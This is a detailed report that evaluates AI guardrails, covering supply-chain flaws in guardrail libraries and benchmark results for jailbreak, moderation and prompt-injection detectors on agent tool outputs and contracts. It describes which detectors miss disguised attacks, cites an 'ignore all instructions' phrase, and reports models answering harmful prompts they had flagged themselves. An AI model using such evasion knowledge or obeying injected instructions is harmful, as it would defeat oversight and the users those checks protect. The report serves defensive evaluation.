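Most software advisories concern mistakes by a project's own programmers. One example is CVE-2024-45858 in Guardrails AI, a library that lets developers describe their checks in an XML file. From version 0.2.9 until the fix in 0.5.10, a malicious file could make the library run code on the user's machine, according to OSV's *CVE-2024-45858* (2024). The vulnerability has a severity score of 7.8.

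Leo Ring, an intern at the security company HiddenLayer, found the flaw. According to the timeline in HiddenLayer's *Eval on XML parameters allows arbitrary code execution when loading RAIL file* (2024), the company first contacted Guardrails AI on 8 July 2024. Guardrails AI replied eight days later with an e-mail address for the report but did not fix the flaw until 17 September, after HiddenLayer wrote again to say it was about to publish. HiddenLayer gives 0.5.0 as the last affected version, but OSV's list runs to 0.5.9, so users of the versions in between who read only HiddenLayer's notice could have thought they were unaffected.

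This flaw was present in many versions, but an attacker had to persuade somebody to load a malicious file. In the May compromise, a user only had to install and load the new version. Upgrading fixes an ordinary flaw, but a user who ran a malicious release has to replace credentials even after removing the package.

A more serious flaw concerns the Guardrails Hub, the company's catalogue of validators. When a developer installed a validator, versions up to 0.6.7 ran a script named in the validator's description without properly checking it. Anyone who published a malicious validator could therefore run code on the machines of developers who installed it, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-31233* (2026). Since outsiders can submit validators, users depend on how carefully Guardrails AI reviews them. In June 2026 GitLab still listed no solution. Its range of affected versions ended well before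 the current release, however, so it is unclear whether a later version had fixed the problem.

GitLab rates this flaw 9.8 for severity, slightly above the 9.6 for the May compromise, although its entry mentions no attack. The scores estimate how bad an attack could be, so they are a poor guide to how much harm has occurred.

### Which protections would have helped

The table applies five common measures to the three compromises and the 2024 flaw. The verdicts are inferences from the published causes.

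| Measure | LiteLLM, March | Guardrails AI, May | LiteLLM, October | CVE-2024-45858 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning an earlier version | yes | yes | yes | no, it keeps the flaw |
| Checking a new release's hash | no | no | no | no |
| Waiting three days to update | yes | yes | yes | no, it delays the fix |
| Short-lived publishing credentials | probably | possibly | no | no |
| Checking provenance records | probably | possibly | no | no |

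PyPI lists a hash, a kind of checksum, for each file. In March the attackers published through LiteLLM's real account, so PyPI listed the correct hash for a malicious file, and a download checked against it would have passed, as Snyk explains. Hashes are more useful in a lock file, which records the exact version and hash of every dependency. An installer that follows a lock file from before the attack does not fetch the new release. A lock file also covers dependencies of dependencies, which pinning only the guardrail library does not.

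A project that publishes with short-lived credentials, such as those PyPI's Trusted Publishing system issues, has no long-lived upload key for a compromised scanner to steal. Short-lived credentials would probably have stopped the March attack in the form it took. They are less certain to have helped Guardrails AI, because an attacker who can start a company's automated processes may be able to make one of them publish a release.

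In March the attackers uploaded directly to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's normal process. If LiteLLM had already been publishing provenance records, a missing one could have alerted users. In October the company's own process built the malicious version. In that case, a signature correctly identifies where the release came from but does not show whether it is safe.

PyPI recommends that developers set their installer to ignore releases less than a few days old, and gives three days as an example. A three-day wait would have protected against all three attacks, since each malicious package was gone from PyPI within hours. But the setting applies only to packages, so it would not have protected a team that downloaded LiteLLM's "latest" container image in October. It also depends on somebody else finding the problem during the wait. Security researchers scan new packages, but an ordinary user raised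 the alarm in March, and if everyone waited three days, there would be fewer users to catch problems early.

### Pinning and fresh detection

Pinning keeps out a malicious release, but the pinned detector ages. Taking every release immediately has the opposite problem.

A delay of a few days is a reasonable compromise. Three days is longer than any of these malicious packages remained available, and short compared with the months that usually pass between a detector's training and its replacement. Urgent security fixes need an exception. PyPI notes that Dependabot and Renovate, which update dependencies automatically, skip the delay for security updates by default. But this only works if the update is identified as a security fix. A release that updates a detector to recognise a new jailbreak would normally have no advisory, so it would still be delayed.

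Developers could also pin the code and update the detector's weights separately. This keeps detection current without accepting new code, but it moves part of the risk to the weights. PyPI's quarantine does not cover models on Hugging Face, and someone who replaced a detector's weights could make it ignore certain texts without adding any malicious code. A cautious team would test each new set of weights on its own examples before using it, then pin that exact revision.

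### Why few advisories may mean little scrutiny

LiteLLM published more security advisories after it began looking harder for flaws. After the March attack, it hired the security firm Veria Labs to audit its gateway and started a bug bounty program. It soon disclosed one critical and two high-severity flaws, all fixed in version 1.83.0 (LiteLLM). A bug bounty report led to another advisory, and two outside researchers found a way around the gateway's login checks. Flaws like these are just as dangerous when nobody reports them. A small guardrail package with one maintainer and no audit could have similar flaws but no advisories, and an archived package may have nobody left to write one.

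Automated ratings can miss weaknesses in how a package is produced. In May 2026, depscope rated version 0.10.0 of Guardrails AI's library "safe to use", with no known vulnerabilities and 25 out of 25 points for security. That version was clean, but the score did not reflect the risk that an attacker could take over the process that produced the next one.

Advisories may also start to arrive later. LiteLLM plans to distribute fixes for its most severe flaws through a private registry before publishing them, because attackers can use AI agents to work out an exploit from a public fix. The reasoning is sound, but anyone without access to the registry would unknowingly stay exposed for longer.

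Even a complete set of advisories would leave out a guardrail's most important failure, missing harmful text, because vulnerability databases do not normally treat a missed attack as a software flaw. GitLab's entries for Guardrails AI all concern malicious code or ways to run it. A detector can therefore miss half of all attacks and have no advisories.

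## Controlled comparisons of moderation and misuse detection

Evidence on missed attacks has to come from tests. In a controlled comparison, researchers run several detectors on the same labelled texts and count the errors. The broadest public comparison is BELLS-O, in which Waibl and colleagues tested 33 systems from 17 developers. Some are specialised detectors, and the rest are LLM judges, all given the same short prompt.

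### How the team built BELLS-O

To test input moderation, the team collected 1,100 harmful prompts, 100 in each of 11 categories such as hate speech, self-harm and cyber attacks, and 300 harmless ones. In most categories, the team wrote 30 prompts by hand, took 40 from public datasets and generated 30 with a language model. Two authors approved every prompt and left out borderline cases. To test output moderation, the team had an uncensored model answer the prompts, which gave 1,300 prompt-response pairs. The authors checked only 200 of the 1,000 harmful pairs by hand.

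The team then used 13 known jailbreak techniques to rewrite 720 of the prompts, including harmless ones, which produced 6,406 texts. A tool from another group produced 9,069 more, and four public datasets supplied further jailbreaks and prompt injections.

In an early run, a small Mistral model scored about 97%, far ahead of the other systems, but the generated prompts had come from an uncensored version of a Mistral model. The team suspected that the Mistral detector was recognizing a shared writing style. After a different model paraphrased the prompts, the detector's score fell to 94%, while the other systems' scores changed little. A similar bias may remain because Claude Haiku 4.5 helped choose the generated prompts and, as a judge, detected 77.4% of them, compared with 57.8% of the rest.

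### Results by task

The table shows selected results. For jailbreaks and prompt injection, the time is an average over both tasks.

| Task | System | Type | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input moderation | Qwen3Guard 8B | specialised | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 |
| Input moderation | gpt-oss-120b | LLM judge | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 |
| Input moderation | Lakera Guard | specialised | 89.6% | 20.3% | 0.21 |
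| Input moderation | Llama Guard 4 | specialised | 70.4% | 2.0% | 0.29 |
| Input moderation | Claude Haiku 4.5 | LLM judge | 64.6% | 0.0% | 0.68 |
| Jailbreaks | Lakera Guard | specialised | 95.3% | 81.9% | 0.21 |
| Jailbreaks | GPT-5.2 | LLM judge | 90.5% | 15.9% | 1.25 |
| Jailbreaks | LLM Guard | specialised | 63.4% | 50.4% | 0.02 |
| Prompt injection | Lakera Guard | specialised | 95.6% | 14.4% | 0.21 |
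| Prompt injection | PIGuard | specialised | 92.1% | 0.3% | 0.21 |
| Prompt injection | gpt-oss-120b | LLM judge | 69.2% | 2.6% | 2.46 |

On moderation, the best specialised detectors and the best LLM judges perform about equally well, and the differences between them are not statistically significant. Performance varies much more within each type, with detection rates for inputs ranging from 18.3% to 94.9% among specialised detectors and from 61.9% to 93.5% among LLM judges. Choosing a good system therefore matters more for a developer than choosing between the two types.

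LLM judges did better than specialised detectors on jailbreaks. Their median detection rate was higher on three of the four datasets, and their median false-positive rate was 14.2%, against 50.4% for specialised detectors. They were also much slower and often more expensive. GPT-5.2 cost about $1.05 per 1,000 texts, and LLM Guard about 1.3 cents. Neither type comes close to catching every jailbreak. Prompts using one of the 13 techniques evaded 17 of the 19 systems more than half the time.

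Waibl and colleagues wanted to measure harmful intent, so they counted a harmless request inside a jailbreak as harmless and treated flagging it as a false positive. That choice is debatable, because a customer who wraps a question about parcels in a known jailbreak is probably testing the system's defences, and many developers would be happy to block the message. Lakera Guard's false-positive rate of 81.9% on jailbreaks therefore does not mean that it would flag four in five ordinary messages. Its rate of 20.3% on plainly harmless prompts, measured with the default settings, is more worrying.

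Two specialised detectors beat every judge on prompt injection. The comparison put the judges at a disadvantage because they were prompted to decide whether a text was harmful, and many injections in the test contain no harmful request. Most of the detectors' lead comes from one of the two datasets. On the other, PIGuard detected 99.0% of the injections and GPT-5.2 detected 96.0%.

### The earlier finding that LLM judges win

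In BELLS, the predecessor of BELLS-O, LLM judges had outperformed specialised products. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, simply asked six general-purpose models whether a prompt was harmful and compared their answers with those of five specialised products on 990 plain prompts and more than 5,000 jailbreaks. The six models had the six highest combined scores, from 0.926 for GPT-4 to 0.825 for Mistral Large. The best product, NeMo, scored 0.820.

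LLM Guard caught 79.9% of the jailbreaks but only 0.2% of plainly harmful questions. The headings for these two rates appear to be swapped in the paper's summary table, judging by its breakdown by type of harm. Meta's Prompt Guard showed the same pattern. Missing harmful questions is a less serious failure for Prompt Guard because it is meant to detect attacks on the model, and a direct question about bomb-making is not an attack. The result still matters to anyone who installs a jailbreak detector expecting it to moderate content.

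The comparison between specialised products and LLM judges is also less clear because NeMo, the best specialised product in this test, used GPT-3.5 with a detailed prompt and was therefore an LLM judge itself.

BELLS-O only partly confirms the earlier finding. LLM judges still have an advantage on jailbreaks, but they have none on moderation and do worse on prompt injection. Newer detectors explain some of the change, but the choice of products to test probably explains more. WildGuard, a moderation model from 2024, detected 92.5% of harmful inputs in BELLS-O, so at least one strong specialised model already existed when Mariaccia and colleagues published, but they had not included it. Mariaccia is also an author of BELLS-O, so it is reassuring that the second study revised the first one's conclusion.

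### A 57-point drop on new prompts

Benchmark scores may also fail to carry over to new prompts. In November 2025, *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten downloadable guardrail models from Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA, Alibaba, Allen AI and a community project on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard 8B had the highest overall accuracy, but it fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

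Young suspects training overlap. Public collections of harmful prompts are obvious training material, and a detector that has already seen a test prompt can recognise it without being able to recognise others like it. Suppose that a detector catches 60% of unfamiliar attacks and that half of a test was in its training data. If it catches all the familiar prompts, its score is 80%. In general, if *s* is the share of familiar prompts and *r* the detection rate on unfamiliar ones,

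measured detection rate = *s* + (1 − *s*)*r*.

A rival that catches 70% of unfamiliar attacks and has seen none of the test prompts would score 70% and rank lower, although it is the better detector. Developers can cause overlap accidentally, because prompt collections often borrow from older ones.

Young acknowledges that the drop does not prove overlap. Accuracy also counts harmless texts that a model correctly lets through, and about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with only 10 of the 145 new ones. This difference alone lowers the accuracy on new prompts of any model that rarely flags anything. Llama Guard 3 8B's accuracy fell by 26.2 points, but its detection rate, calculated from Young's totals, was about 22% on public prompts and 19% on new ones. Qwen3Guard's drop remains when measured the same way, with its detection rate falling from about 91% to 29%.

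The new prompts are also written differently: most public prompts ask openly for something harmful, while many of Young's put a request in a plausible professional setting. Some of the labels are doubtful. One example of a new attack is the question "What security mechanisms protect against social engineering?" A trainee in a security team could easily ask this, so letting it through may be correct.

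BELLS-O is a better test of memorisation because it compares public prompts with handwritten ones that are plainly harmful. Qwen3Guard detected 97.9% of the public prompts and 91.0% of the handwritten ones, a gap of 7 points. The gap was 12 points for GPT-5.2 and 29 for Llama Guard 4. Overlap with training data may explain part of these gaps, but the handwritten prompts may also be harder. Because Qwen3Guard's gap was only 7 points, most of its 57-point drop on Young's prompts is probably due to their subtlety rather than memorisation. Failing to detect those prompts is still a weakness if they are harmful.

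Young also found that two models sometimes answered a request instead of classifying it. This happened in 13.6% of responses from NVIDIA's Nemotron model and 11.1% from IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B. Young warns that this turns a safeguard into a source of harmful text. But applications do not normally show a guardrail's output to users, so the more likely result is that the software cannot read a verdict from it.

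### Tests by companies that sell guardrails

Guardrails AI announced a public ranking in *Introducing the AI Guardrails Index* (2025). Waibl and colleagues count 24 systems in it, across six categories that include jailbreaks, personal data and off-topic requests. The front page of the *AI Guardrails Index* lists the company's own product as the "Best Model" in all six.

Some of these leads are small. For detecting hallucinations (false or unsupported statements by a model), Guardrails AI lists a score of 0.766 for its own product and 0.752 for Bespoke Labs' Minicheck. The test had 693 samples, so this difference could easily be due to chance. The same page lists Minicheck as about six times faster.

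A second vendor study, *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kuamr, Birur and colleagues, 2025), reports much weaker results for Guardrails AI. Kuamr, Birur and their colleagues all work for Enkrypt AI, which sells one of the products they tested. They measured performance with F1, which combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flagged texts that are really harmful. On five sets of attacks, the Guardrails AI product scored between 0.600 and 0.819, and Enkrypt's service scored higher on every set. Enkrypt's service also scored higher, 0.864 to 0.620, on texts that the researchers had selected from Guardrails AI's own jailbreak dataset. Yet Guardrails AI calls itself the top performer for jailbreak detection. The two companies used different texts, so both may have reported their numbers honestly.

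A vendor's interest in the results matters most where someone has to make a choice, such as which texts to include, which settings to use for rival products or whether to publish at all. It is not evidence that the vendor's data are false. Enkrypt's service scored a perfect 1.000 on a set of long prompts, which Enkrypt had compiled to test a weakness of guardrails that can read only a limited length of text. NeMo Guardrails came second with 0.840. But Enkrypt also published results that favour its competitors, including those on SAGE, another set by its researchers, where its service scored 0.904, behind NeMo Guardrails and all the LLM judges.

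Vendors can also test products that outsiders cannot. Young left out commercial services because their terms restrict adversarial testing, and Waibl and colleagues could not get access to two commercial guardrails. Rejecting all vendor tests would leave some products with no comparative evidence.

Outsiders can check a test if they have the texts, the code, each product's exact version and settings, and the individual verdicts. According to *The Most Comprehensive AI Guardrails Benchmark Is Here*, Guardrails AI has released the dataset and code for its index, which lets anyone rerun the comparison. But a rerun would not show whether the company had tuned its detectors on similar texts beforehand. To check that, outsiders would need a description of the training data or a new test set that a third party keeps private until the test.

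Outside testers vary in independence. BELLS-O had a grant from the UK AI Security Institute and declares no competing interests. Artificial Analysis, a testing company, ran its guardrail benchmark in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes guardrails. That benchmark plots the detection rate against the share of safe texts allowed, which is useful because F1 alone doesn't show which kind of error a detector makes.

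A vendor can also choose which outside tests to advertise. In *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, IBM Research announced that its Granite Guardian models held six of the top ten places on GuardBench, a third-party ranking. BELLS-O supports the claim that these models are good, reporting a 93.1% detection rate for one of them. But GuardBench compiles its prompts from existing sources, so the models may have been trained on some of them even though the tester is independent. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* compares 14 models on 79,331 samples, which also come from existing sources (four public datasets). A sample that large makes random error tiny but does not remove any overlap with training data.

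### Specialised detectors and LLM judges in use

Speed is the clearest advantage of specialised detectors. Their fivefold speed lead on moderation in BELLS-O shrinks to about threefold when only hosted services are compared. Kumar and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's time per text from 2.2 to 8.6 seconds. The model's F1 rose from 0.546 to 0.769 on long prompts but fell slightly on another set of jailbreaks.

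Small detectors can also run on a developer's own machines, so the developer does not have to send personal data to another company. Some LLM judges can too, such as gpt-oss-120b, whose weights are public, but a model with about 120 billion parameters needs far more expensive hardware than one with 8 billion.

Predictable behaviour depends more on who runs the model than on its type. Waibl and colleagues compared their results with a run about six months earlier. Qwen3Guard 8B, which they ran themselves, changed by 0.4 points on inputs. The detection rate of GPT-5.2 fell by 4.3 points for unknown reasons, although the team had requested the same version. Lakera Guard, a specialised detector that is also a hosted service, showed a rise in its false-positive rate on inputs from 16.0% to 20.3%.

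A judge's accuracy can also vary unpredictably with its prompt. GPT-5.2 classified 93.9% of texts correctly with the short prompt that BELLS-O used and 86.1% with a longer one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better with the longer prompt, at 84.5% compared with 74.5%, so BELLS-O understates how accurate that model can be. Some judges also fail to return a usable verdict, which happened with the smaller gpt-oss-20b on about a fifth of the inputs.

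The argument for judges is that their broader understanding of text helps them handle disguised attacks and harmless texts that look odd. Developers can also change a judge's policy by editing its prompt, without training anything. A separate judging step can be useful even when the judge is the same model that answers users. Mariaccia and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the prompts it had itself classified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half.

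For ordinary moderation at high volume, a good specialised detector running on the developer's own hardware is the sensible default. An LLM judge is worth the delay and cost where jailbreaks are likely and requests are few. A larger judge may not catch more attacks. In most of the pairs that Waibl and colleagues compared, the newer or larger model improved mainly by raising fewer false alarms.

### What a ranking says about one application

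Five models appear in both BELLS-O and Young's test. The table gives their detection rates on harmful prompts, which were plain requests in BELLS-O and mostly jailbreaks in Young's test.

| Model | Waibl and colleagues | Young |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.9% | 82.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 93.1% | 77.1% |
| WildGuard | 92.5% | 78.0% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 87.6% | 44.8% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 18.3% | 44.9% |

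The same three models lead in both tests, so the rankings seem good enough for drawing up a shortlist. The rates do not carry over from one test to the other. Even the leaders' rates differ by 13 to 16 points, and Nemotron's differ by 43. Some of this difference comes from the test software rather than the texts. When Young tried different prompt templates, 13% to 21% of Nemotron's outputs could not be read as verdicts, and ShieldGemma 2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% depending only on the template.

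Averages also hide large differences between kinds of harm. *GuardSet-X* (2025), a benchmark covering eight fields such as finance and law, reports that the performance of many of the 19 models tested varied widely across risk categories. For a mental-health service, the figures on self-harm matter more than the overall ranking. In BELLS-O, GPT-5.2 detected 89.5% of all harmful inputs but only 66.6% of those about self-harm, while the much smaller Ministral 3B detected 96.2% of the self-harm inputs. GPT-5.2 detected 95.2% of harmful model responses about self-harm, so it could be a reasonable choice for checking the service's responses but a poor one for checking users' messages.

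BELLS-O leaves out much of what a real application receives. Its moderation prompts are short, clear-cut and almost all in English, and none of its tests uses multi-turn conversations or real traffic. The texts are also fixed, so the results are weak evidence of how well a guardrail would stop an attacker who keeps adjusting their prompts.

Developers can fill in part of this by running two or three shortlisted detectors on their own traffic. False positives are easier to measure than detection rates because harmless texts are plentiful. If a detector flags none of 3,000 typical messages, the upper end of the 95% interval for its false-positive rate is about 0.13%, a tenth of what it would be if the detector flagged none of BELLS-O's 300 harmless prompts. Harmful texts are harder to collect because a new application may have seen few attacks. Developers may have to start from the published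 detection rate for the most similar category and add examples as they find them.

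## Tests of prompt-injection detectors on realistic inputs

BELLS-O consists mostly of short prompts. A detector that protects an agent (a language-model application that calls tools to carry out a task) has to screen longer and more unusual texts, such as calendar entries, bank records, web pages and whole contracts, where indirect prompt injections appear. In tests on such texts in 2025 and 2026, several popular detectors did much worse than on BELLS-O, and a detector that led one test often did badly in another.

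### Mozilla.ai's test and its harmless examples

In *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, Mozilla.ai (2025) ran ten open detectors on BIPIA, a benchmark of injections hidden in emails, tables and other documents. PIGuard, which also did well on prompt injection in BELLS-O, caught 96% of the injections in emails and 94% of those in tables. Sentinel had the next-highest rate on emails, 82%, but caught only 2% of the injections in tables. Mozilla.ai concluded that PIGuard is a strong guardrail against indirect prompt injection.

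The choice of harmless texts weakens this conclusion. Mozilla.ai took 11,248 harmless prompts from a moderation dataset and used no harmless emails or tables, so a detector could have separated attacks from harmless texts partly by whether a text looked like a document or a chat message. PIGuard's precision and detection rate imply that it also wrongly flagged about a quarter of the harmless prompts. This is hard to see from the F1 scores because attacks made up two-thirds of the table test. A detector that flagged every text would have scored 0.80 on that test, compared with PIGuard's 0.91.

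Mozilla.ai also had two judge models decide whether an agent's tool calls were correct in 13,054 examples. The judges' F1 scores were 0.38 and 0.09. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised the weaker judge's score to 0.5, but its verdicts changed a lot from run to run. Neither model was built for this task, as Mozilla.ai notes, so the results are weak evidence about judge models in general.

### Tool outputs that are harmless by construction

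Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, collected harmless texts for testing detectors from two simulated agent environments. AgentDojo covers office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging, and τ-bench covers customer service for a shop and an airline. Both include the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran those calls without any language model or attack and saved the outputs, 339 from 97 AgentDojo tasks and 1,533 from 675 τ-bench tasks. Because these outputs contain no planted injections, every alarm a detector raises on them is false.

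To get injected outputs, Liu took AgentDojo's published attacks, inserted them in places where an outsider could write, such as the description of a calendar event, and ran the same calls again. Liu counted an output as injected if it differed from its clean version. Liu first tried searching the outputs for the attack text, but AgentDojo changes line breaks when it formats them, so the search missed every output with one common attack. Those outputs would have counted as harmless, and correct alarms on them would have counted as false alarms. τ-bench has no built-in places for attacks, so Liu added published attacks from another benchmark, InjecAgent, to product names, which a marketplace seller could plausibly control.

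Liu tested fifteen detectors, from classifiers released in 2023 to models released in 2026 specifically for agents. Liu also tested two LLM judges, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, which were given the user's request along with each tool output. Liu measured false alarms at each detector's default threshold. To measure detection, Liu set each threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of the harmless texts in that test. This makes the detection results comparable, but it slightly overstates how well the detectors would perform in practice, because a developer has to choose a threshold before seeing the texts.

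The table shows selected results, with the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate in the last three columns. ProtectAI v2 is the classifier in LLM Guard's prompt-injection scanner. For BIPIA, Liu used harmless emails, tables and code answers that match the attacked ones.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped | Harmless τ-bench outputs flagged | Detection, AgentDojo | Detection, τ-bench | Detection, BIPIA |
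|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v1 | 3.5% | 12.4% | 5.1% | 0.7% | 23.3% | 0.4% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
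| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Judge (Qwen2.5-7B) | – | – | 4.4% | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Judge (Llama-3.1-8B) | – | – | 5.4% | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

*A dash means that the source gives no value.*

### How false alarms add up over a task

Liu counts a task as stopped if the detector flags any of the task's harmless outputs, because the application then either discards information the agent needs or waits for a person.

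False alarms therefore compound. If a detector flags a share *f* of harmless outputs, a task produces *n* of them and the false alarms are independent, then

share of tasks stopped = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

AgentDojo has 339 outputs over 97 tasks, or about 3.5 per task. With ProtectAI v2's false-positive rate of 30.1%, the formula gives 1 − 0.699^3.5, or about 71%, close to the 69.1% that Liu measured. The formula gives nearly the same figure for PIGuard, but the measured share was only 59.8%. PIGuard's false alarms are probably more concentrated in the same tasks, and a second false alarm has no further effect on a task that has already stopped.

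Even a false-positive rate of 1% is high for an agent that reads many tool outputs. If a task involves 20 outputs and a single flag stops it, a 1% rate stops about 18% of tasks. Stopping no more than 1% of tasks would require a rate of about 0.05%, and none of these tests is large enough to confirm a rate that low. Horizon-Labs flagged none of AgentDojo's 339 outputs, but the 95% interval for its false-positive rate extends to about 1.1%.

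A developer who tests a detector only on ordinary text could easily miss this problem. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's tool outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench's. The flagged outputs contained no instructions. In one banking task, PIGuard gave its highest score, 1.00, to a short message confirming that a password had changed.

Many of the false positives come from formatting. AgentDojo returns records with a label before each value. When Liu removed the labels, PIGuard's false-positive rate in the test with injections fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while its detection rate at the default threshold stayed at about 74%. At the stricter threshold, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of injections. Sheltron has a setting that describes where a text came from, and declaring the texts as tool results lowered its false-positive rate on τ-bench from 85.6%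 to 4.4%. Developers can make changes like these for free.

### Why a good score on BIPIA did not carry over

At its default threshold, PIGuard caught 73.1% of AgentDojo's injections. It caught only 2.1% when the threshold was set to allow a 1% false-positive rate, or about six false alarms among the test's 585 harmless outputs. Many of PIGuard's most confident alarms are false, so a threshold high enough to meet that limit also misses almost all the injections.

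A few texts can therefore change a result greatly. The Llama judge caught 55.3% of AgentDojo's injections, but the 95% interval runs from 26.6% to 75.2% because a handful of harmless outputs had high scores. Small differences between detectors in the AgentDojo column mean little, but the gap between 2.1% and 82.2% is far too large for a few texts to explain.

Liu used Kendall's rank correlation to compare the fifteen detectors' rankings across benchmarks. The correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. For detection, the correlation between BIPIA and AgentDojo was 0.01. PIGuard came first on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo. Even the two agent benchmarks had a correlation of only 0.28, and none of the detection correlations was statistically significant. Prismor caught 72.2% of injections on AgentDojo and 15.2% on τ-bench, while Sheltron caught 20.1%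 and 95.2%, respectively.

False-positive rates carried over between the two agent benchmarks much better than detection rates did, with a correlation of 0.67. A developer can therefore learn something about false alarms from tests on another agent's tool outputs, but should be wary of choosing a detector by the detection rates in those tests.

### The training-data audit

Only two of the fifteen detectors, PIGuard and Horizon-Labs, have training data that can be audited from public information. Liu searched this data for exact copies of benchmark text.

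PIGuard's training data contained 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, including whole emails and tables with and without attacks. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half, and PIGuard's makers followed that division, so none of the test attacks appeared in the training data. Limiting the test to these unseen attacks lowered PIGuard's detection rate only from 97.9% to 95.1%. But the unseen attacks came from the same source as the others and appeared in the same kinds of document, so PIGuard's training had effectively prepared it for them.

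PIGuard's training data included 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. When Liu put all 62 into τ-bench's product names, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the tool outputs containing attacks from its training data and 55.8% of those containing the other nine. Training on an attack's text did not help PIGuard detect it when the surrounding text was new. With only nine attacks outside the training data, the test could have missed a small benefit, but a large one is unlikely.

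By contrast, Liu found no attacks from any of the benchmarks in the five public datasets that Horizon-Labs' makers used. Those datasets contain documents and tool responses with planted instructions, and Horizon-Labs led both agent benchmarks.

Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs whose form resembles their training inputs. The evidence supports this for PIGuard and Horizon-Labs, but Liu's conclusion does not explain every result. Sheltron was also trained on agent inputs, but it caught only a fifth of AgentDojo's injections. Prompt Guard 2's documentation mentions no such training, yet the larger version caught more than half of the injections on both agent benchmarks. Liu suggests that AgentDojo's attacks resemble the direct prompt injections in older training data, which would help some detectors that were not trained on tool outputs.

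The finding also makes training overlap harder to detect. A search for duplicates would have found no overlap between PIGuard's training data and BIPIA's test half, although PIGuard's score there is weak evidence of how it performs on other documents. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured the same effect by training classifiers on 18 datasets. When the test texts came from the same datasets as the training texts, the AUC (the chance that a classifier scores a random harmful text above a random harmless one) was 0.996. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin tested on each dataset after leaving it out of training. Across four underlying language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

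This is partly because many datasets contain only attacks or only harmless texts, so a classifier can do well by recognising the dataset. Fomin trained another classifier to identify which dataset a text came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time.

### Contracts

Contract review is a difficult case for a prompt-injection detector. The other side in a negotiation writes the document, can add text freely and has a motive to influence the review. Contracts with no injection are also full of instructions, because they set out what each party must do.

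In *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026) tested eleven detectors on 683 private and 510 public contracts. All three researchers work for Ivo AI, which sells contract review and supplied the private contracts from its own service. They split each contract into pieces short enough for the detector and counted the contract as flagged if the detector flagged any piece. To measure detection, they added nine kinds of instruction to 60 contracts from each collection.

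The table reports detection as paired AUC, the chance that a detector scores a contract higher with an injection than without one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Detector | Private contracts wrongly flagged | Public contracts wrongly flagged | Paired AUC, private | Paired AUC, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.513 | 0.493 |
| ProtectAI v1 | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.504 | 0.506 |
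| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.729 | 0.656 |
| Wolf Defender | 5.0% | 4.1% | 0.648 | 0.682 |
| PIGuard | 8.6% | 12.0% | 0.700 | 0.795 |
| Horizon-Labs | 15.4% | 11.8% | 0.898 | 0.888 |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 17.4% | 6.1% | 0.702 | 0.652 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 60.6% | 42.5% | 0.369 | 0.519 |
| TestSavant | 78.6% | 78.0% | 0.476 | 0.646 |
| deepset | 91.4% | 100.0% | 0.828 | 0.588 |
| DistilBERT | 92.4% | 100.0% | 0.681 | 0.563 |
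| Five fixed rules | 0.3% | 0.0% | – | – |
| Judge (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 1.7% | 5.0% | 0.982 | 0.969 |
| Judge (Claude Opus 4.8) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.000 | 1.000 |

*A dash means that the measure does not apply.*

Some of the high rates arise because the detectors check long contracts in pieces, and one flagged piece is enough to flag the whole contract. For most of these detectors, the median contract splits into 13 pieces. If false alarms were independent across pieces, flagging 7% of harmless pieces would be enough to flag 61% of contracts, which is about ProtectAI v2's rate on the private contracts. Longer contracts are more likely to cause a false alarm, so a company that writes long contracts could get slower service for no good reason.

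The five fixed rules are regular expressions that the team wrote from well-known attack phrases before looking at any scores. They caught 22.2% of the attacks, or two of the nine kinds. That is a poor rate, but no detector beat the rules on both detection and false alarms. Horizon-Labs had the best result of the eleven when limited to flagging 1% of harmless contracts, catching 38.0% of attacks in private contracts and 31.5% in public ones. The smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 raised no false alarms, but its paired AUC shows that it barely responded to the attacks.

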